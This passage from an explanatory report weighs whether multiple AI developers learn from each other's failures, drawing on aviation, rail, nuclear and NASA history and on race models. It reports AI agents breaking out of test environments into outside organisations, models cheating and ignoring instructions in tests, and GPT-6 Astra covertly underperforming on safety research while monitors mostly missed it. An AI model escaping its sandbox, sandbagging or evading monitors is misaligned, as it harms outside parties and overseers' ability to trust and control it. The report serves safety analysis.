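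After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Two weeks would help with faults that somebody is already looking for, but Anthropic took about seven months to notice its first break-in.

None of this had visibly slowed the field by December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new top models in November, although a delay in pre-training would show up only in 2027. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's steps but called them not nearly enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead, so China would have to slow down too. The group wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious.

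### Whether warnings change much

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known sceptical argument in a 2022 essay, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He treated COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them. Soares argued that if governments could not coordinate on banning research that few people make money from, they would not coordinate on AI, which is far more profitable and harder to control.

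The comparison has weaknesses. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, so many people never saw the pandemic as a warning about research, whereas nobody disputes whose models entered Hugging Face. The United States also acted eventually, when Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. But that was one country's funding decision, and it came five years after the pandemic began, which is a long time in AI.

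People who expect warnings to work can point to how quickly companies acted in 2026. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot. By late September it had paused training twice, and the heads of rival companies were publicly asking for a slower pace. But Soares was mostly writing about governments, so a company repairing its own tests does not contradict his argument. Similarly, during the pandemic, vaccines arrived in under a year while international rules changed slowly.

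It is also hard to know how much of the change the break-ins caused. Anthropic's call for a way to pause, its freeze on training environments and its big security effort all came earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the speed of AI progress since about the summer as its first reason for slowing down. Amodei also wrote that the six-week delay was not due to any incident. The chief executives' agreement in September came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning. The break-ins were one cause among several, though they probably made all of this easier to defend to investors and colleagues.

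Soares's argument fits the record up to December better for governments than for companies. Developers quickly adopted lessons that required some engineering work and computing power, and they accepted short delays. The agreement between Trump and Xi goes further than a strict reading of his argument would predict, but the two countries can share information without giving up their places in the race. Every pause that followed the July break-ins was voluntary, and the developer could end it at any time.

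## What airlines, railways, nuclear plants and NASA show about learning from failure

Frontier AI developers have had only a few serious failures to learn from, nearly all recent, while airlines, railways and nuclear power companies have had decades of them. Researchers have tried to measure whether one company's accidents make others in its industry safer. The evidence suggests they often do, though usually because an outside body investigates the accidents and gets all the companies to change.

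### Whether companies learn from each other's accidents

Freight railways provide the most direct evidence. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) found that, from 1975 to 2001, American freight railways learned more from other railways' accidents than from their own. But the lessons mostly came through outside agencies, which recommended changes after particular accidents or changed the rules after seeing a pattern across the industry. The premise that lessons reach competitors therefore holds for railways, as long as someone passes them on.

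In an earlier paper, *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) used the accident costs of the largest American freight railways over the same years to study when a railway learns from others. As a railway's accident rate moved away from the level it aimed for, the railway learned less from its own experience and more from other railways'. If AI companies behave the same way, a developer satisfied with its record will be slow to learn from a rival. Anthropic was an exception in July 2026, when it searched its records without knowing of any break-ins of its own.

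Near misses can teach more than disasters. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined how American banks' chances of survival changed after other banks and thrifts (savings institutions) failed or nearly failed. Banks benefited more from trouble in their own area than from trouble far away. Other banks' near-failures helped more than their failures did, perhaps because a bank that recovers shows others a remedy as well as a mistake. A bank might also benefit by gaining a failed competitor's customers, but that wouldn't explain why near-failures helped more, since they leave the competitor in business.

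The finding about local banks fits OpenAI's caution about lessons from models trained in different ways. Lessons seem most useful when they come from a company in similar circumstances.

### Varied accidents and repeated ones

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, looked at 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, poor maintenance and birds, and measured their variety with this formula:

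variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose accidents all came from pilot error scores 0, and one whose causes fall evenly into four categories scores 1.39. Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether airlines with more varied causes over the previous three years had fewer accidents and incidents. They controlled for the number and severity of earlier events and for the airline's size, age and profits.

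The average rate was about 4.1 events per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation rise in the variety of causes across an airline's accidents was associated with 1.7 fewer events. A similar rise in the variety of causes within each accident was associated with 0.9 fewer.

An airline executive gave an example of how varied accidents might help an airline learn. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane and had an accident. Within a year, mechanics on another plane forgot to replace the engines' drive covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. Two icing accidents would probably have led the airline to blame the pilots. Because the accidents were so different, it looked for something they shared, and found that its culture put leaving on time above almost everything else.

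Airlines learned much less from repeated errors of the same type. Those that had more errors of one type did not later have fewer of them, except in accidents with only one cause. This resembles the history of reward hacking, which AI developers have seen in various forms since 2016.

Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety in each airline's own accidents, so a single AI leader whose models failed in varied ways could benefit just as much. The study offers weaker evidence about learning from competitors. The largest airlines were the only ones that did not seem to learn from the variety of their own accidents. Their accident rates fell instead as the whole industry flew more miles, which Haunschild and Sullivan take as a sign that these airlines learned from others. But aircraft also improved and rules changed as total miles rose, and the study can't separate the effects of those changes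 from learning.

The airlines that did learn from the variety of their own failures were mostly specialists, which flew only one or a few types of aircraft. They also had more room to improve, with 7.4 events per 100,000 departures compared with 2.8 for airlines with mixed fleets. Haunschild and Sullivan suspect that complex organisations handle complicated lessons badly because people in one part don't know what people in another are doing. Large AI companies probably have the same problem, as OpenAI's missed warnings in 2026 suggest.

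### How far to trust these studies

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004 and found that organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) adds that knowledge gained from success was lost more quickly than knowledge gained from failure. Launch failures are very hard to hide, which may have helped organisations learn from them. According to Morgan, in *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Madsen advised organisations to learn from smaller and cheaper mistakes.

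However, the usual way of measuring this kind of learning can find it where there is none. Researchers typically try to predict each outcome from the number of successes and failures so far. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this method on many sets of random data, each with 1,000 attempts that all have the same 1% chance of failing, so no learning occurs. The method nearly always finds strong evidence that past failures improved performance.

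This is partly because the number of successes rises between one failure and the next while the number of past failures stays the same, and each such stretch ends with a failure. The calculation therefore associates more successes with a higher chance of failing. To fit the data as a whole, it must then associate each past failure with a lower chance of failing.

The paper also applies the method to American liver transplants. The method appeared to show that hospitals had learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it finds in random data. A safer method compares each operation with the previous one at the same hospital. In 111,619 operations, a patient was slightly more likely to die within a day if the previous patient had done so, which is the opposite of what learning would produce.

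The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study of rockets, Baum and Dahlin's of railways and Haunschild and Sullivan's of airlines among work with similar methods. Being listed doesn't refute them, because each used its own controls. The result about varied causes is probably safer than most because it uses a three-year moving window instead of a cumulative count. But airlines with more accidents also had more varied ones (correlation 0.82), so it is hard to separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of accidents.

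Records of accident causes are also flawed. *The Complexity of Failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites an analysis in which investigators attributed 96% of American aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006 largely to the flight crew. A change in the recorded causes may partly reflect a change in whom investigators blame.

The studies indicate that companies can learn from each other's failures, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. The railway evidence suggests that this learning happens mainly through investigators and regulators.

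### How aviation spreads a lesson

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

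In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), enough to admit mistakes to it. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

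People hide many failures because they fear blame. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, asked executives what share of their failures deserved blame, and they usually said 2% to 5%. But they admitted to treating 70% to 90% as though somebody were at fault. Many airlines have tried to remove all blame from a pilot's decision to break off a landing. *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* describes a "no fault go-around policy", under which nobody questions the pilot for doing so. An AI company could likewise promise not to question an engineer who stops a training run.

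A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts, but the board writes the conclusions, and people suing for damages can't use its report as evidence. The board can't make rules. It sends recommendations to the FAA, which must answer within 90 days and can order every airline to fix a fault in a given type of aircraft.

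Safety orders are necessary because airlines don't always copy each other, even when they fly the same aircraft. Haunschild and Sullivan give the example of Concorde, which both British Airways and Air France flew. British Airways recommended modifying the aircraft's water deflectors in 1995, but Air France had not done so by the time one of its Concordes crashed in 2000, as the crash investigation found.

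The system can fail at the last step. In October 2018, a faulty sensor led software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The crew regained control and landed. The next day, the same thing happened to another crew in the same aircraft, which crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond but left the software in service. Regulators grounded the type only after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 for much the same reason, killing 157 people. Having many airlines did not prevent the second crash, because they had all bought the same design from Boeing.

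### Nuclear plants and their neighbours

The worst accident in American commercial nuclear power also followed a near miss that few people had heard about. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged it to warn other customers, but it had not done so by 28 March 1979. That day, operators of another of the company's reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, made the same mistake at nearly full power, and about half of the core melted.

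The plants' owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO collects reports of unusual events and sends the lessons to all members. It also inspects each plant about every two years, with teams that include staff from other companies, and grades it. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives hear each other's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade raises a plant's insurance costs.

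Joseph Rees titled his standard history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, every owner knew that another meltdown anywhere in the country might close its own plant too, so each company had a strong reason to watch the rest.

INPO's peer pressure had little success, though, until the NRC, the government's nuclear regulator, showed that it was willing to close a plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that their recovery plans were inadequate, and the top executives soon left.

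In 2010 INPO's head told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. The drop wasn't due to INPO alone, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption. INPO also missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

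### NASA and the normalisation of deviance

NASA was the only operator of the space shuttles, and it lost two of them. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each carried a crew of seven, and all fourteen people died.

Challenger's fault was in the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach these rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it burned part of one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seal could survive worse, and formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated this procedure, each time starting from the risk they had already accepted.

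The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people at NASA had mostly followed the rules, although many outsiders believed that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time a shuttle returned safely despite damage, people took it as evidence that the damage was tolerable, and a departure from the design slowly became the new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, Motivation, and Ability to Learn from Failures and Errors*, would call these flights spurious successes, in which a faulty process still produces a good result, making the fault harder to learn about.

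The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. Their evidence looked weak because rings had been damaged on warm days as well as cold ones, and their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. The engineers had not compared flights with ring damage to flights without it. When the presidential commission later made that comparison, it found damage on all four flights below 65°F (18°C) but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

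After losing Challenger, NASA redesigned the failed joint and reorganised its safety staff. Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The shuttle was not designed to be hit by foam, but cameras had recorded foam coming off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Because the shuttle had returned safely each time, NASA had begun to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, and managers turned them down.

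The Columbia accident investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews. They concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam strike had, and that many of the faults behind the Challenger accident had persisted or returned. For example, the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it.

NASA hurried even though it had no rival with a shuttle. Before Challenger, it was trying to fly often enough to justify the shuttle's cost. Before Columbia, managers were working towards a fixed date for a part of the International Space Station. Budgets and political promises can therefore rush a project that has no close rivals. This weakens the case for a single AI leader, which assumes that such a project will go more slowly.

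But a single operator can learn from failure, despite NASA's record. The Columbia investigators compared NASA with the US Navy, which lost the submarine Thresher and the 129 people on board in 1963. The Navy then introduced a strict system for certifying that a submarine's hull and critical parts were sound, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. It also made more systematic use of the Challenger accident than NASA did, and by 2003 its nuclear propulsion programme had trained more than 5,000 people in the lessons.

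Two lost shuttles are a small sample, and a shuttle was far more dangerous than an airliner. Vaughan's account is more useful as a description of how experts get used to a warning sign. AI developers see models cheat and ignore instructions in tests all the time, mostly without serious harm, which is how normalisation starts. An outsider might still find this behaviour alarming, but a rival whose own models did the same might not.

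### What carries over to AI

AI developers could copy some of these arrangements fairly directly, such as confidential reporting for near misses in testing. Crash investigators can't repeat a fatal flight with the same crew, but AI investigators can re-run a failure under changed conditions, as Anthropic did after the break-ins.

Finding the cause is still harder. The Columbia investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across, which settled most of the argument. Anthropic's re-runs did not establish the cause of its break-ins as clearly.

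Lessons about aircraft and reactors also stay useful longer than lessons about AI models. The 737 first flew in 1967, and many American reactors have run for more than 40 years. A year-long investigation can still protect thousands of flights. In 2026, a year-long AI investigation would probably describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because they knew where every aircraft was and could forbid it to fly. A government can likewise have a closed AI model withdrawn, but not an open-weight one. A plane crash, however terrible, also harms a limited number of people and leaves the industry able to learn from it, and nobody can promise the same of a failure of a much more capable AI.

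Another advantage for the nuclear companies was that most of them were local monopolies in 1979. They sold electricity in different places, so one company could tell another how to run a reactor without losing customers. Airlines compete, but mainly on fares and routes, and they buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers. AI developers, by contrast, would have to explain faults in the systems they compete on.

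Kristina Dahlin, co-author of both railway studies, thinks an organisation needs willingness, ability and opportunity to learn from failure, and that it learns nothing if one is missing. Copenhagen Business School's *Learning from failure is harder than we think* explains that by opportunity she means both information and time. More AI developers would supply more information, but racing would leave less time to use it. Dahlin also warns that an organisation with too many failures spends its time dealing with immediate problems instead of learning systematically.

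Airlines, railways and nuclear plants made much of their progress with many operators under one national rule-maker, an arrangement that differs from both unregulated competition and a single project. The operators supplied accidents and near misses to learn from, and the rule-maker could force the slowest operators to change. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would resemble INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, without a federal regulator like the NRC behind it, although INPO needed the NRC at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

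## When extra developers add more danger than knowledge

The urn objection is that each extra project adds another chance of a catastrophe that might leave nobody able to learn from it. On this view, extra developers are worth having only if their lessons lower everyone's risk enough to offset the added danger.

### The break-even point

Suppose that each project to build very powerful AI has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of five projects causes one is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. For five projects to be as safe as one, each project's risk q must satisfy

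1 − (1 − q)^5 = 0.05

This gives a q of about 1.0%, so learning would have to cut each project's risk roughly fivefold. With two projects, each would have to halve its risk to 2.5%, and with ten, each would have to reduce it to 0.5%.

A single leader would also learn from its own failures. If that lowered its risk to 3%, five projects would each need to reach 0.6% to match it, and a fivefold reduction beyond what one leader could achieve alone is large. In Anthropic's simulated replay of the Mythos 5 break-in, the rate of severely harmful actions fell less than threefold between that model and newer ones. Anthropic tentatively attributes its newer models' less biased reasoning to changes in its own training rather than anything it learned from rivals.

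The projects may also share some of the risk. The table applies the beta-factor model to five projects with a 5% risk each. This model separates common causes from causes that affect only one project.

| Share of risk common to all | Chance of a catastrophe | Break-even risk per project | Fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 1.0% | 80% |
| Half | 14% | 1.7% | 66% |
| Nine-tenths | 6.9% | 3.6% | 28% |
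| All | 5% | Just under 5% | Any |

If the projects share all the risk, they succeed or fail together, and any useful lesson makes five projects safer than one. But projects that similar also have the least to learn from each other. A critic can't dismiss extra developers as copies and also count each one as a separate 5% risk. Supporters have the opposite problem if they want developers to be different enough to learn from each other but similar enough to share a single risk.

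A common cause can still produce separate events. The faulty tests at Irregular had much the same cause for four developers, but the developers' models broke into different organisations on different dates. Likewise, if five companies' models share a dangerous flaw, there could be five separate chances for it to cause harm. This is the worst combination, because the extra developers increase the danger but reveal only one flaw.

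The commenter who raised the urn objection did a similar calculation for theft. If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model, but a 33% chance against each of three projects, the chance of stealing at least one of the three models is 70%. Forethought doubts that the comparison is so simple, because a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large one could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones together.

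### How racing lowers safety

These examples keep each project's risk at 5% however many rivals it has, but racing would probably raise it. If hurrying raised the risk to 8%, each of five projects would have to cut its risk almost eightfold for their combined risk to match a lone project's 5%.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the best-known model of this effect. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

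A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds x to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

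s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams lead to less safety because each expects to lose anyway, so it gives up less by gambling.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when e is 1. A low μ means teams can gain a lot by skimping on safety, and a high μ means capability mostly decides who wins.

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
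|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Knowing rivals' progress can make the race much more dangerous, as the last column shows. When every team's capability is public, the leader needs only enough of a margin to discourage the second-best team, and its safety level is its lead divided by e. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions, and the lead is usually narrower when there are more teams.

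When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely in a large field. This explains the exception in the table, where five teams are slightly safer than two.

Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch AI's index at the end of November 2026. In the public version of the model, two tied leaders would take no precautions. That is too pessimistic about companies that have delayed models over safety. The model's teams choose their safety level only once, and they can't make agreements or watch each other and respond. They also can't learn from failures, because the first AI ends the race.

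In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so extra developers add danger only by lowering safety. The extra chances of disaster in the urn objection would add to that danger.

The result about information concerns knowledge of rivals' progress, so it isn't an argument against sharing safety lessons. But the two can be hard to separate. When OpenAI explained how its agents got into Hugging Face, it also told competitors how well its unreleased models could hack.

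### Later models of the race

Economists have since built models with more realistic companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

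*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race during the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which three companies at full speed get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates of the real risk.

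| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from faster racing. Labs race because each bears only part of the danger it creates and can win customers by arriving first. A racing lab will delay another month only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as it would have to under a common rule.

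The labs in Gan's model don't learn from each other, so the model includes the danger that extra labs add but not the knowledge they could share. It does, however, indicate the effect of faster learning. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster and the three labs kept their pace, their risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs speed up because the work is safer, so the risk falls only to 66%. That is still higher than the 53% for two labs without the improvement.

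Labs respond in the same way to a safety rule that doesn't limit their speed. If each had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall to 54%, but they would also put 75% into making AI more capable, up from 50%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

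Racing is not always the outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The outcome depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two cutoffs:

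(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit falls as its rival's capability grows. If the hazard is below the first cutoff, neither firm holds back permanently. Above the second cutoff, keeping pace with safety is stable and racing forever no longer is. Between the cutoffs, either can happen, and two firms that would both prefer restraint may still race because neither gains by slowing down alone.

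With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at 0.9 of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes easier to sustain. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety learning makes labs race faster. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch and respond to each other, and because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less when safety advances quickly.

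This also qualifies the finding that information is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival sees it and reacts. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can react seems more realistic for companies that release a model every few weeks and adjust to each other's releases.

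Apart from any technical lessons, a warning shot (a visible failure) may also give the leaders enough reason to slow down if it persuades both of them that the hazard is high. It would help much less if it persuaded only one of them.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more optimistic. In *AI races*, he argues that companies are unlikely to cut safety to very low levels, because other arrangements would leave all of them better off. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or agree to publish their safety research. But competitors would still need a way to enforce any such agreement.

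An experiment with human players gives some support to fears about racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

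The main predictions failed. People took about as many risks with a 90% maximum as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. But they were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the planned tests had failed, so the patterns are weaker evidence. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

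Racing may reduce learning as well as caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, and that officials afraid of falling behind a rival country could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. With secrecy, each developer would learn less from the others while also having less time to make its own discoveries.

### What has happened to safety testing

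In 2025, some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months (TechBriefly, 2025). A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

Public documents show short safety-testing periods but no steady decline in their length. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the periods that developers and testers had disclosed, and spot-checked the results. The table gives some of these periods.

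| Model | Release | Time for an outside tester |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (UK AI Security Institute) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

All of these are shorter than the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most serious risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Nobody knew at the time that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January.

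Testers had also complained about the quality of their access by July 2026. They often had to share a single connection with capped use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. In one example from Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK institute could not properly test the final version to verify the fix.

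It is hard to know how much of this to blame on competition. Companies now release models more often, and a small update may need less testing than GPT-4 did. Tests have also become more expensive. One evaluation firm told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying secret software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A single leader could also limit testers' access, and those who fell out with it would have no other frontier developer to turn to.

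Competition did not stop OpenAI from holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company's head of safety systems said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI's tests had found the model worse than before at reporting its own actions accurately and at staying within what users had authorised. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, so OpenAI accepted a visible commercial cost by delaying. But it was also under political pressure, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

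### How rivals reward safety

Forethought points out that competition can also improve safety, because rivals expose each other's faults and some customers want safer products. The summer's break-ins support the claim that rivals expose each other's faults. Forethought also thinks governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing among Western developers.

Companies compete on measurable safety. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it reported the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. It also reported that the model behaved better than other developers' models. But Mythos 5 then did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK institute's test. A model can lead on published safety scores and still have serious faults that customers could not have detected from those scores.

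Models of the race also differ on how rivals respond to a careful company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slowly itself. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize for leading relative to what every surviving lab keeps. At Gan's baseline values, a little restraint by one lab doesn't slow the others, and more restraint slows them only partly.

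### Lessons that arrive too late

Anthropic's January incident became public on 9 September, between 32 and 36 weeks after it happened. Anthropic and OpenAI released a flagship model every 19 days on average, so they released about 12 during this learning lag. Chinese developers released more than 20 in the same period.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. It next released Mythos Preview, but only to selected partners because the model was so capable, and then Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 was substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 in all areas.

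Nearly all of the delay was in detecting the incident, which Anthropic found in August and disclosed within weeks. If Anthropic had noticed it in January, it could have closed the internet connections before its next incident in April, and Irregular could have warned Google before Gemini's break-ins in May. Finding that one failure seven months sooner might have prevented most of the others.

Lessons that arrive late are also less likely to apply. Suppose, for illustration, that a lesson has an 80% chance of still applying after each new generation of models. After k generations, its expected value is 0.8^k of the original. If a developer produces a new generation every month and receives the lesson seven months late, the expected value is 0.8^7, or 21%, of the original.

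A single leader that develops more slowly can make up for having fewer lessons than each of five such developers. If each of the five receives half of its rivals' lessons, it has three times as many as it would have alone, and together they are worth 3 × 0.21, or 0.63. A single leader with the same lag but a new generation only every three and a half months has a third as many lessons, but they have to last through only two generations, so they are worth 0.64.

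The result changes if everyone learns faster. With a two-month lag, each of the five developers has lessons worth 1.92, compared with 0.88 for the single leader. A short lag therefore helps many developers more than it helps a single leader, because a delay causes them to lose more lessons.

Some lessons keep their value better than this. A description of how one model reasons may be out of date by the next release, but checking that a test has no internet connection is worthwhile for any model. A lesson with a 95% chance of surviving each generation would have about a 70% chance of surviving seven.

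AI could shorten the lag by doing more of the detection and diagnosis. In Anthropic's wider search for break-ins, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. At five minutes per record, this would take one person working 2,000 hours a year about 380 years. But AI also helps developers build the next model faster. If it halves both the lag and the time between generations, developers still learn each lesson the same number of generations late.

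Developers also need to trust the AI that does their safety research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. Such a model could produce lessons sooner, but they could be wrong.

Progress was very fast in late 2026, but there is less evidence of a sudden jump. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that their effect on the speed of its own AI research was in line with current trends, and METR's tests supported this judgment. That does not rule out acceleration, because the trend itself may be steepening. In late September, 22 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that each generation of AI could speed up the research that produces the next.

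Such feedback would leave less time to learn from failures when learning mattered most. In the scenario Gan uses, progress at full speed takes 15 months to reach the halfway point in capability and only three more to reach the end, and those three months account for three-quarters of the danger. If a failure at the halfway point took seven months to find and explain, as Anthropic's did, the explanation would come four months after progress had reached the end. Even a delay of about six weeks, which is how long OpenAI's first warning went unheeded, would use up half of the remaining time.

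### Failures that give no warning

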